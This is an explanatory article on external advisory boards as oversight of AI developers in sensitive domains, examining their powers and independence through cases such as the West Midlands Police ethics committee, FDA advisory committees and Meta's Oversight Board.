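# External advisory boards as oversight of AI developers in sensitive domains

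## What an external advisory board is

An external advisory board is a standing group of outsiders that a company convenes to review its products or policies. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) for mental health care, policing and medicine began to set up such boards in the 2010s. The members are usually specialists in the field, lawyers and academics, and some boards also include people the tools affect. The company chooses at least the first members, decides what information they can see, and can usually reject their proposals. Much of the debate about these boards is about whether they can constrain a company under those terms.

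*Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, by Drukarch and Viktorova, traces the idea of external advisory boards to medicine, where bioethics committees examine experiments on people before they begin. AI companies adopted the mixed panel of outsiders, but mostly without the committees' power to stop an experiment.

The definition excludes a consultant who writes a single report, because a board stays in place and can return to a matter. It also excludes a campaign group that criticises a company, since the company did not convene it. The members must also review something, which means examining what the company has made or plans to make and forming a judgement of it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, use the broader term "ethics board" for any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour,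 including committees of employees. They suggest that such a body could advise the directors, oversee the release of new models, help to assess risks, check how the company manages risk in general, interpret the company's published principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. They reserve "external" for a board that is a separate legal entity with a contract with the company, but people commonly call a board external if its members come from outside the company, whether or not it is a legal entity.

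### Developers, deployers and affected people

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI tool and decides how it behaves. The deployer is the organisation that puts the tool to use, such as a hospital, a police force or a helpline. Affected people are those whose lives the tool changes, whether or not they use it or agreed to it. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when a company offers its own chatbot to the public.

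The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, makes nearly the same distinctions. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as one who develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and brings it to market under their own name, and a "deployer" as one who uses a system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a deployer may take on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. For example, an ambulance service that set a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency calls could take on a developer's obligations.

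The AI Act includes "affected persons" in its scope under Article 2, but none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers them. An earlier parliamentary draft did define the term, according to the copy kept by Digital Policy Alert. The gap matters because a developer and deployer normally have a contract in which they can settle who does what, while a man whom the police arrest on a false match has no contract with either.

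### What makes a domain sensitive

A domain is sensitive when errors fall on vulnerable people, are hard to undo, and are hard for those people to detect or avoid. Most of these criteria have counterparts in Article 7 of the EU AI Act, which sets out what the European Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list. The factors include whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome, whether their status, authority, knowledge, circumstances or age puts them in a vulnerable position relative to the deployer, and whether the outcome can be easily corrected or reversed. The Act never counts an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Article 7 has no separate item for whether people can detect an error, though its reference to knowledge partly covers this.

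Existing professional duties are another sign that a domain is sensitive. Doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients, meaning they must put the patient's interests first, and they answer to professional bodies if they breach it. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) contrasts this with AI development, which has no equivalent of the patient, no long professional history, and no comparable legal and professional accountability. Companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders. So when an AI tool takes over part of a doctor's or counsellor's work, that work passes to people who have no such duty to the patient or client. This criterion is probably better treated as evidence than as a requirement, because an AI companion for lonely children would be sensitive even though no profession has ever had that job.

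A chatbot that answers people in a suicidal crisis meets every criterion. Its users are vulnerable almost by definition, and a bad answer can contribute to a death. They are poorly placed to notice bad advice, and late at night they may have nobody else to ask. A clinician can lose their licence for mishandling such a conversation, but software engineers face no such penalty because they aren't licensed.

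A general-purpose chatbot that people consult in a crisis is a harder case. According to a commentary in Just Security, OpenAI added mental health features to its main chatbot despite calls for caution, including some from former employees. But even without such features, people's use of the chatbot in a crisis would make the domain sensitive, whatever the developer intended. The European Commission's draft treats high-risk uses similarly. Under the draft, a developer cannot avoid the high-risk category by excluding a use in its terms of service while promoting it in its marketing.

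Police face recognition compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of known faces and returns likely matches. The people at risk are those in the database, who did not choose the tool and may never learn that a search took place. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested and jailed in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, describes a worse case, in which a woman who spent six months in jail alleges that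 North Dakota police treated a match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest. A court can compensate her only after the harm is done. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

In the Kentucky case, according to the complaint, police department policy treated a match only as a lead, which officers had to confirm by other means. This professional duty bound the detective but not the developer, and if the complaint is right, it did not protect Osorio. The tool is therefore not harmless just because a human is supposed to check the result. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft, a developer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement.

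Whether software counts as sensitive depends on how it is used. A spelling checker in ordinary use meets none of the criteria. The writer sees each correction, can reject it, and can switch to another program. The AI Act's *Recital 53* gives a similar example of a low-risk tool, one that improves the language of an existing draft, on the reasoning that the AI adds only a layer to finished human work. In the European Commission's reading, however, an improvement must not change the rights, protection, or legal or economic position of the people concerned. A checker that silently replaced one drug's name with another in a hospital's discharge letters would fail that condition and meet most of the criteria for a sensitive domain.

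The criteria also reach further than the law's list, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specified uses within those areas count as high-risk. Medical devices come under the high-risk rules separately, through product safety law. A chatbot that comforts people in distress, but doesn't sort emergency calls and isn't a medical device, may well fall outside both the list and the product safety route. Its developer could have no obligations under the high-risk rules while working in an area where mistakes can kill people, which is one reason for having voluntary boards.

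### Six bodies that are not advisory boards

Companies, journalists and scholars use "board", "council" and "committee" almost interchangeably, so a body's name is less informative than who appoints it, what it may see, what it may decide, and whom it answers to. The entries below describe the usual arrangement, though individual bodies differ.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may see | What it may decide | Whom it answers to |
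|---|---|---|---|---|
| External advisory board | The developer | What the developer shows it | Recommendations, rarely more | The developer; the public, if it publishes |
| Board of directors | Shareholders | Anything in the company | Company policy, and who runs the company | Shareholders and courts |
| Internal ethics committee | Management | Internal files, within limits management sets | Advice, or approval under company rules | Management |
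| Research ethics committee | A hospital, university or public body | The plan of a study, before it starts | Approval, changes or refusal | Its institution and research regulators |
| Trust that appoints directors | The company's founders at first, later often the trustees | What the trust agreement allows | Who fills certain directors' seats | The terms of the trust |
| Third-party evaluator | The client, or a government | The system or records under test | Findings; a certificate where the law requires one | The client, or the authority that accredits it |
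| Regulator | The state, under statute | Whatever the law lets it demand | Orders, fines, withdrawal from the market | Legislature and courts |

A company's board of directors has more power than any other body inside it, but boards do not always set themselves up to use that power on safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, and nine scored 10 percent or less for oversight by a risk committee of the board. OpenAI was one of the two highest scorers, because its directors' Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and the board can reverse a decision. But Just Security criticises this committee on the grounds that its decisions are not public and that its existence did not prevent the mental health features. The board's power to reverse decisions is of little use to outsiders if they cannot find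 out whether it has ever done so.

Members of an internal ethics committee know the company far better than outsiders can, but they depend on it for their salaries. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI. Some companies have both kinds of body. *SCOR* (2025) notes that the software maker SAP has an internal AI ethics committee and an external advisory board. A description of "SAP's ethics board" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which one.

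External advisory boards developed from research ethics committees, but they lack the committees' power to prevent research from starting without their approval. A company that changes a chatbot for millions of users usually needs no such approval, because the law does not ordinarily treat a product update as research on human subjects. A trust that appoints directors, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, influences decisions indirectly by choosing some of the people who make them.

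People most easily confuse advisory boards with third-party evaluators, since both are outsiders who look at a product. An evaluator tests a system or inspects a practice and reports what it finds. For example, it can measure how often a face recognition tool returns a false match. It normally isn't assigned to judge whether the police should have the tool at all, but an advisory board can consider that if its mandate is wide enough. Like advisory boards, evaluators have little power to make a developer act on what they report. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make the most advanced models safe.

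A regulator can restrict a company's products without its consent, which no advisory board has the authority to do. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it could no longer provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch them off for everyone, and the public got Fable 5 back only on 30 June. Rasser regards the order as a blunt instrument, and the episode does not make a good case for regulation. In Europe, market surveillance authorities will enforce the AI Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses, but lawmakers have postponed the start to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission.

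### A test case: Anthropic's national security council

On 27 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with eleven members, including two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting secretary of defense and two former heads of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Its stated purpose is to help Anthropic "identify and develop high-impact applications" for the United States and its close allies, deepen partnerships with government, and support standards for responsible use in national security. Reuters described the council's aim as deepening ties with Washington. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department at the time.

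The council meets most of the definition. It is a standing group that a developer convened, and its members come from outside, though Richard Fontaine is a slightly less clear case because he also sits on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But little of the council's work is review. Finding new uses for a product is business development, and deepening partnerships is closer to sales than to scrutiny. Only the work on standards resembles review, and those standards are for the industry as a whole.

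To oversee a company, a body must be able to find out what the company does, judge it by a standard, and bring about a consequence. Anthropic's announcement of its council mentions no right to see test results or contracts, no standard that the council applies to Anthropic, and no duty on either side to publish or respond. When discussing tests of its models for nuclear, biological and cyber risks, the company credits other bodies: the Energy Department's nuclear experts, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK AI Security Institute.

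The council's influence lasts only as long as the company chooses to listen, and nobody outside can check whether its members have ever warned against a project. Much of its work may have to stay secret, though, and a private warning from one member, a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, might stop a bad project faster than any published report. Whether anyone would give such a warning also depends on who the members are. They know government from the inside, as customers of this technology, and Anthropic named nobody to speak for the people whom an intelligence agency might use it to watch.

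So the council is external and advisory, and on its published terms it does not oversee Anthropic. Anthropic never presented it as an overseer, so this does not imply bad faith. But an observer would be wrong to count it as a safeguard because its members are eminent and its name contains the word "advisory". If the same eleven people had access to test results and a right to publish their conclusions, the council would be closer to an oversight body.

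### The main cases by date

DeepMind Health, the medical arm of a Google-owned AI company, appointed a panel of independent reviewers in 2016. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, formed its AI Ethics Board in 2018. In 2019 the West Midlands police in England gained an ethics committee and Google announced an external council. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) dates the launch of Meta's Oversight Board to the same year. The dispute over data sharing at Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, dates from 2022, and Axon announced a new council late that year. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI followed in October 2025. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta's board turned to other companies' AI models in July 2026. On 1 October the board addressed AI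 developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

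## The difference between advice and oversight

A board's advice amounts to oversight only if the board has access to the facts, a standard to judge them by, and a judgement that carries consequences. Without access to test results, even a board with a clear standard can only judge the company's own description of its product. If there is no agreed standard, the company can dismiss the board's findings as its members' personal taste. And if nothing follows from the board's judgement, the company can treat it as one more opinion. A board can have more or less of each, depending on the specific powers the company grants it.

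### Seven powers in rising order

The order here runs roughly from the power that costs a company least to the one that costs it most.

At a minimum, a company can brief its board. Members learn what the company chooses to show them, and they can privately warn it about problems its staff have missed. Briefings take some hours to prepare and carry a small risk of leaks. But members can't ask about a product they have never heard of.

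Consulting a board before a decision is much more valuable than briefing it afterwards, because changing a design costs the developer much less before launch than after. But the company has to reveal unreleased plans and wait for the board's answer, which could take up to three months if the board meets quarterly.

A board that chooses its own subjects can examine matters that management would rather leave alone. Without this power, it might do good work on everything it is shown but never see the product that causes harm. Giving a board this power means that the company loses control of the agenda, and its staff have to find documents that they never prepared for outsiders.

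A board that can publish its findings can affect what happens outside the company. Journalists, customers, regulators and people suing the company can all use a published finding, which is why companies are reluctant to allow publication. Publishing can also limit what the board learns, since engineers may speak less freely if they expect what they say to be published.

A company can easily ignore advice if nobody has to explain why. A duty to respond commits the company to answering recommendations publicly, with reasons. Somebody senior must write down the grounds for a refusal. Outsiders can later compare those grounds with what happened, and a court may one day read them.

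A power to delay lets the board hold up a release for a fixed time, or until it gets information it has asked for. A delay can cost the company a lot of money if a competitor launches first, but the company still makes the final decision. Delay is most valuable when people are still testing a tool, because they may find a fault in the meantime.

A board with the power to forbid takes the decision away from the company altogether. Meta's Oversight Board has a version of this power over individual posts. A company under such a board must accept the board's mistakes, including any refusal of a tool that would have helped people.

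A board probably moves from advice to oversight roughly when it can publish its views, provided it also has access to the facts. If it can't publish, any consequence of its advice depends on the company's goodwill. But a board with a stronger power doesn't automatically have the weaker ones. A board that could block a release but saw only management's slides might well protect people less than one that could read the test results and publish its assessment.

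### An early map of the choices

In April 2023 Schuett and colleagues published one of the first systematic treatments of how to design such a board. They focused on developers of the most advanced AI systems and assessed each option by how far it would reduce serious harm to large numbers of people. They covered a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources, and concluded that no single design suits every company.

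They argue that the value of a board's work depends heavily on the company's existing governance. Advice to the directors helps if they have the expertise and the will to act on it. A review of risk management adds little if the company already has an internal audit team, but a lot if it doesn't. They consider the decision to release a model one of the best points for a board to intervene. A board could, for example, press the company to offer a model through an online service that it can monitor, or to release a smaller version first and watch for misuse. They also warn that a board could make things worse by helping to assess risks, because other teams may rely on its work and check less carefully themselves.

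A board that is a separate legal entity can bind the company by contract, is less exposed to pressure from inside, and could serve several companies at once. But it takes longer to learn how the company works, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to one. A board of employees has more information about the company, but management can disband it. Even with a binding contract, a board cannot force the company to comply. At worst, the company would be liable for breach of contract.

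Their advice on membership is mostly meant to prevent the company from shaping the board over time. They suggest that a separate committee choose the first members and that the board choose their successors. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and a member's views on a case should never count as such a reason. The boards they list had between 8 and 22 members, and no external board seemed to require full-time work. Axon's first board held two official meetings a year, and members received $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting. Two meetings a year might be enough to discuss a policy, but they are hardly enough to check a company's risk assessments.

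A board will tend to do nothing if its decisions need too large a majority or too many members present. If only the company can call an extra meeting, the board cannot react to an emergency. Schuett and colleagues prefer that the company fund the board through a trust, several years in advance, so that it can't use the money as leverage. They also warn that a company may supply information late or bury the important part in a long document, and they recommend that members cross-check the information with employees and auditors.

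These arguments rest on reasoning and examples. There was little evidence on outcomes in 2023, and the paper cannot establish which combinations of features work. Its conclusion that other structures already serve every function of an ethics board also seems less convincing in sensitive domains. An internal audit team can test a policing tool for errors, but it is unlikely to include anyone the police have repeatedly stopped and searched.

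Several of the paper's examples are out of date. It cites DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, but Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council now makes recommendations on whether to develop or deploy a model. Axon's first board had collapsed before the paper appeared, and the paper notes its replacement. The paper also suggests, as a topic for further research, that a company might let an ethics board appoint some of the company's directors, a power that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now has.

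### The West Midlands data ethics committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, is both developer and deployer, because data scientists in its Data Analytics Lab build tools for its own officers. Since 2019, a committee has advised on the Lab's projects. Its advice goes to the chief constable, who runs the force, and the Police and Crime Commissioner (PCC), an elected official who holds the force to account. This police committee has left a better public record than most company boards, and researchers have studied it closely.

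The committee's original rules, West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), provide for two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant, and four local residents who need no particular qualifications. The police, the commissioner's office, a human rights campaign group, and an organisation working on crime prevention or social exclusion each supply a member. The commissioner chooses most members, with the chief constable's agreement, and they serve three-year terms without pay.

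The committee reviews a project after the force's executive team has approved it. Members receive the papers about a week before the meeting. The Lab's staff present the project, answer questions and leave the room, and the committee then chooses among six forms of advice. It can recommend approval, approval with minor amendments, approval with major amendments, or rejection. It can also ask for more information or, for a tool already in use, advise the force to continue or change course. Members judge projects against ten principles, including that a use of data should be necessary and proportionate and should not discriminate. Under the rules, a lawful project is not necessarily an ethical one.

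The chief constable and the commissioner must consider the advice but need not follow it. If they reject it, they must tell the committee and ordinarily give reasons. This is weaker than a full duty to respond, because they owe the explanation to the committee, not the public. The minutes, briefing papers and advice appear on the commissioner's website, except for confidential matters, but the chief constable and the commissioner make the final decision on what to withhold. When somebody asked for details of the force's AI projects in 2025, West Midlands Police referred them to the committee's papers.

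Under the 2019 rules, the committee could not choose its own subjects. Its remit covered only the Lab's work, and the chief constable could withhold exceptionally sensitive or urgent projects. It would therefore never have reviewed an ordinary commercial chatbot on an officer's computer. This turned out to be a real gap, though not necessarily one the committee should have filled. The JC reported that the chief constable apologised for an error about a football match in intelligence on Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters, and that he traced the error to Microsoft's Copilot.

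The best-known project that the committee opposed was Most Serious Violence, a tool for predicting who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. It came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a national programme that the Home Office funded and West Midlands Police had helped to found. The programme's briefing to the committee described the tool as nearly ready for use (National Data Analytics Solution, 2019). A police representative later recalled offering the committee predictions with a 54 percent likelihood, and the committee repeatedly answering that this wasn't good enough. Taken at face value, that figure means that 46 of every 100 people the tool picked out would not have committed such an offence, but the police might still have visited them at home.

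It then emerged that the code contained an error and that the true figure was much lower. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme shelved the tool partly because of the committee's objections. The committee's influence is hard to judge, because a tool with such a serious fault might have failed anyway. But its members had objected on the basis of the higher figure, before the true one was known. In a later paper for the committee, the National Data Analytics Solution (2022) stressed that a separate project on violent crime involved no predictive modelling.

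Oswald and colleagues interviewed ten members of the committee, six people from the Lab and the police, and ten representatives of community groups. They also read the minutes and inspected two of the Lab's tools. They found that the committee had a second clear effect, on a model that estimates which known offenders will move on to high-harm crime. The Lab removed records of stop and searches that had found nothing, because the committee feared they would carry over bias in how officers choose whom to stop. A police interviewee said the removal did not make the model less accurate. The committee also had some influence before any meeting. Lab staff described turning down colleagues' ideas that they were not prepared to defend in front of the committee.

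A board can also receive the facts and still miss something, as happened with the same model. In the force's evaluation for September 2021 to April 2022, the model classified 92 percent of offenders correctly, but its precision was only 38 percent, meaning that most of the people it flagged did not go on to high-harm crime. Both figures can be true because few offenders make that move, about 54 in every 1,000 as implied by the reported rates. The model would catch about 41 of these and miss 13, while wrongly flagging about 66 others. Precision had fallen since the original tests. The committee received the evaluation in November 2022, yet Oswald and colleagues found nothing in the minutes about the fall. The harm was probably limited, since offender managers made little use of the predictions and a rebuilt version did much better in its first tests. Still, a committee of unpaid members who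 meet quarterly will sometimes overlook a number like this.

Members also could not reliably find out what happened after they gave advice. No public document systematically recorded whether the force had followed it, and no rule set when a working tool should come back for review. One member hoped that stalled projects really had stalled, but admitted "there's the tiny chance they're progressing and no one's telling us". Lab staff often could not explain how officers would use a tool, because that was not their decision. An assistant chief constable attended the May 2023 meeting (West Midlands PCC, *Ethics Committee minutes and advice 10.05.23*, 2023), but by March 2024 the chair was asking whether a senior officer would attend in future (West Midlands PCC, *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024*, 2024). The chair, the law professor Marion Oswald, had already written to the government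 asking for a review process built into the development and purchase of technology, with proper resources and the support of senior leaders (Oswald, 2023).

The people involved disagreed about the committee's purpose. The commissioner regarded it as a key way of holding the force to account, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024). One police interviewee called it a source of tactical advice, and complained that finished tools went unused while staff waited for permission that the rules did not require. If so, the committee could delay tools in practice, although nobody had formally given it that power.

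Oswald led the study of her own committee, and a second researcher was also a member. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory* states that other members of the team carried out the interviews and analysis. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, so the favourable findings deserve more caution than the unfavourable ones. The evidence for the two changes to tools is fairly strong, however, since police interviewees described both and briefing papers confirm the removal of the search data.

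The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. According to the West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, the panel's concerns led the force to tell callers to the non-emergency number when they were talking to a chatbot, and a redesign let callers bypass the chatbot and reach a person. The panel also asked for another look, after further work, at a tool for predicting serious harm in stalking cases. This is the panel's own account, but an outsider could check both chatbot changes by telephone. Elworthy (2026) reports in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* that Cambridgeshire is now getting a panel of independent experts on police AI too.

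### Two older institutions

Medicine has much longer experience with non-binding advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug or medical device, convenes committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a product, but it doesn't have to follow their votes. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency's final action went against the committee in 22 percent of them, or about 83. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency was stricter than its advisers in three quarters of those cases and more lenient in the other quarter, about 21 cases.

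Agreement was higher in later counts. In a study by Daval and colleagues, which RAPS also reported, the agency followed 262 of 298 committee votes on drugs, or 88 percent. A consultancy's count for 2017 to 2022 came to 86 percent, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare*. In Daval's study, when a committee favoured a new drug, the agency nearly always approved it (142 of 147 votes). Excluding favourable votes on new drugs and new uses, the agency followed 87 of the remaining 115 votes, or 76 percent, including votes against approval. So the agency accepted advice less often when it was unwelcome to the company making the drug. In the earlier study, by contrast, the agency was stricter than its committees in most disagreements, but that study also covered medical devices, and the two may not be strictly comparable.

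High agreement is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the FDA might have reached the same decision alone. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* notes that the agency was less likely to overrule a unanimous committee. Unanimity may persuade the agency, or committees may be unanimous when the evidence is clear enough for the agency's own staff to see it too. The agency also decides which drugs to refer, so the agreement rate leaves out drugs that no committee reviewed. Meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2020 and 2021.

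A more basic difference is that an FDA committee advises a regulator that can keep a product off the market, while a developer's board advises the company that wants to sell it. Even if the FDA follows nearly nine tenths of its committees' advice, that is no reason to expect a company to do the same.

The data monitoring committee of a clinical trial is a closer parallel, because it usually advises the trial's sponsor, which is often the company that makes the drug. In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, and the sponsor doesn't see each group's results until the end. The monitoring committee, a small group of outside clinicians and statisticians, looks at those results while the trial is running. It can recommend stopping the trial because the drug is doing harm, because it clearly works, or because the trial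 has no realistic prospect of an answer, but the sponsor decides whether to stop.

In 2002 the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative, a large US government study, recommended ending a trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women because breast cancer cases had crossed a limit the researchers had set in advance. The government ended the trial after an average of 5.2 years, instead of the planned eight and a half or so.

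A clinical trial's data monitoring committee has no veto, but it has strong influence over the sponsor. It knows more than the sponsor about how the patients are faring. The sponsor accepts the stopping rules before the results are known, so it can't easily dispute them afterwards. A sponsor that ignored the committee's advice to stop would be exposing patients to a danger it had been warned about in writing, and would have to justify that to ethics committees, regulators and possibly a court. An AI developer could copy much of this. For instance, it could agree with its board on a maximum rate of dangerous replies to suicidal users and give the board the test results directly. The comparison is imperfect because a trial has a defined group of patients and a few outcomes to count, while a chatbot can fail in ways nobody thought to measure.

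### Whether oversight requires a veto

The argument that a board without a veto cannot oversee a company runs as follows:

1. A body oversees a company only if it can bring about a consequence when the company falls short.
2. Something that the company is free to refuse does not count as a consequence.
3. A board without a veto can only make recommendations, and the company is free to refuse them.
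4. Therefore a board without a veto does not oversee the company.

The argument is valid. Oversight by definition requires a consequence, and it is reasonable to exclude anything the company can simply decline. But the claim that a board without a veto can only recommend is doubtful. An organisation may be free to refuse a recommendation and still be unable to avoid the consequences of refusing. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted against it, according to RAPS. The agency could overrule the vote, but it could not prevent the outrage that followed, partly because the vote was public. The argument therefore applies to a board that can only talk to the company in private, but not to one that can publish.

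A defender of the veto can reply that the FDA still approved the drug, and that embarrassment is a poor substitute for stopping a harmful product. This reply has some force, and the West Midlands cases support it more than they first appear to. The police gave up very little in the committee's two clearest successes, because removing the search records did not make the model less accurate and the violence tool did not work. The harder test was a dispute over using data on people whom the police suspected but had not charged. The committee resisted, while the force's evaluators wanted the data to improve the model. This dispute was open in November 2022 and still unsettled in September 2024. So there is decent evidence that organisations take advice when they lose little by it, but much less evidence that they do so when following it would mean a real sacrifice.

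The consequences in these examples also depend on outsiders with power over the organization. A trial sponsor answers to regulators, and a chief constable answers to an elected commissioner. A developer's board can have a similar effect only if its findings reach a regulator, a court or a large customer who will act on them. If nobody outside the company has leverage over it, publication may achieve little, and the case for a veto becomes much stronger.

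A veto would not have helped the West Midlands committee with the falling precision of the offender model, because the members apparently did not notice the problem. A veto might even reduce what a board sees, since a company has more reason to keep a doubtful project away from people who can stop it. A board with a veto would also need a right to the test results and enough time to understand them.

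A power to delay may be a reasonable compromise when a board's advice would be expensive to follow. The board could, for example, hold back a crisis chatbot until the developer had produced particular safety results, while the company kept the final decision on whether to launch. The delay would need a fixed limit, or it would turn into a veto. The board would also need to be able to delay a launch against management's wishes without losing its members or its budget.

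## What makes a board independent

A board is independent to the extent that the company cannot steer its judgement. No board that a company sets up is fully independent, because somebody has to pick the first members, pay the bills and decide what the board is for. Boards differ in how hard they are for the company to influence, and in whether anyone outside would notice. A board can also be well protected in one respect and almost unprotected in another. For example, management can still steer a board that has ten years of guaranteed funding if it decides what the board reads.

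### Six ways to steer a board

The simplest way for a company to get favorable advice is to appoint people who are likely to agree with it, or to remove members who don't. Schuett and colleagues suggest the usual safeguard, which is to let the board choose its own new members. Yoshino and Lemos, who both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, also want removal only for cause and fixed, staggered terms, so that only some seats come up at once. Under these rules, the company still chooses the first members, and members may well pick successors like themselves. Renewable terms also weaken independence, because members who want a second term have a reason not to annoy whoever grants it.

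A company that funds its board year by year can punish it by cutting the next budget, without giving a reason. The multi-year trust that Schuett and colleagues prefer protects only the money already in it. As that money runs out, the company regains its leverage, and everyone involved can predict when. Staff are probably more vulnerable than board members, who usually have other jobs.

A company's control over information is harder to guard against. A charter can give a board the right to ask questions and demand documents, but the company can answer a narrow question accurately without being helpful. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino describes the Oversight Board's view of Meta's operations as a "keyhole", though he adds that nobody else outside the company sees as much. Good access also ties board members to the company, because it won't want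 people who know its secrets to work for its competitors.

A company can also define the board's remit to exclude the most important decisions. The safeguard is a written charter that the company can't change alone, along with a right for the board to choose its own subjects. This protection tends to fail gradually if the charter isn't updated as the business changes. A board that a developer set up to review a diagnostic tool may have no authority over a chatbot the developer launches three years later.

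Confidentiality agreements can stop members from telling the public what they know. Some secrecy is reasonable, since no board should publish patients' records. The safeguard is a right to publish without the company's approval, with a short list of exceptions, but its strength depends heavily on who interprets those exceptions. In the West Midlands, the committee did not interpret them. Members may also censor themselves if they expect to lose access for speaking candidly.

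As a last resort, a company can close its board. A separate legal entity with its own money is harder to close than a panel that exists only by management's decision, but the company can still stop paying it and referring cases to it, so that it exists legally but has nothing to do. A long notice period is probably more useful, particularly if the company has to give public reasons for the closure, because it gives the board time to finish and publish its work.

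### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It grew out of two crises that came to a head in 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent, and critics blamed Facebook in part for the massacres of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation from inside the company, says in *Scaling Laws* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had very little to lose when he announced the plan that year. Other platforms, including TikTok, considered creating boards and concluded that their reputations weren't bad enough to require one. If Klonick is right, a company gives up control when it is in trouble and has less reason to as it recovers, so safeguards that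 it doesn't grant at the start may never come.

A public charter sets out the Oversight Board's powers, and a trust holds its money. The current trust agreement, which the board publishes on its website (Oversight Board, 2026), dates from December 2025 and lets the trustees form companies, hire help and sign contracts. If Meta ever withdrew, the trust could use these powers to set up something new.

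The board has 20 members from around the world. Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer, compares its work to judicial review. The board first asks whether Meta applied its own rules correctly to a post, and then whether those rules comply with international human rights law. The second step matters for independence because Meta can rewrite its rules whenever it likes but can't rewrite the treaties. Yoshino prefers human rights law to ethics, which he considers too subjective and insular. But human rights law still leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and it would be of limited help in reviewing a medical tool, where a board would mostly need clinical standards.

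Meta has committed to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on whether an individual post stays up or comes down. The commitment is worded a little more softly than people usually assume. In an amended trust agreement that the Oversight Board (2023) published, Meta and anyone else who pays into the trust state that they "intend to follow the Oversight Board's individual content decisions". It isn't obvious that a court would enforce a stated intention. Yoshino says that in practice Meta has always complied.

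The best evidence that these rulings can hurt Meta's interests is the case of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who threatened his political opponents with violence in a long video speech. Meta had left the video up, and Yoshino concedes that Meta's decision was arguable. The board ordered Meta to remove the video. Board members feared that Hun Sen would respond by banning Facebook or shutting down the country's internet, but Meta took the video down anyway.

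Meta's Oversight Board had issued more than 200 rulings by July 2026, according to Yoshino and Lemos. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* notes that these are a tiny fraction of the millions of requests the board receives, and that a ruling can take months. Klonick thinks the usual complaint about the small number of cases is misguided, because many of the others involve plain mistakes that Meta is happy to correct.

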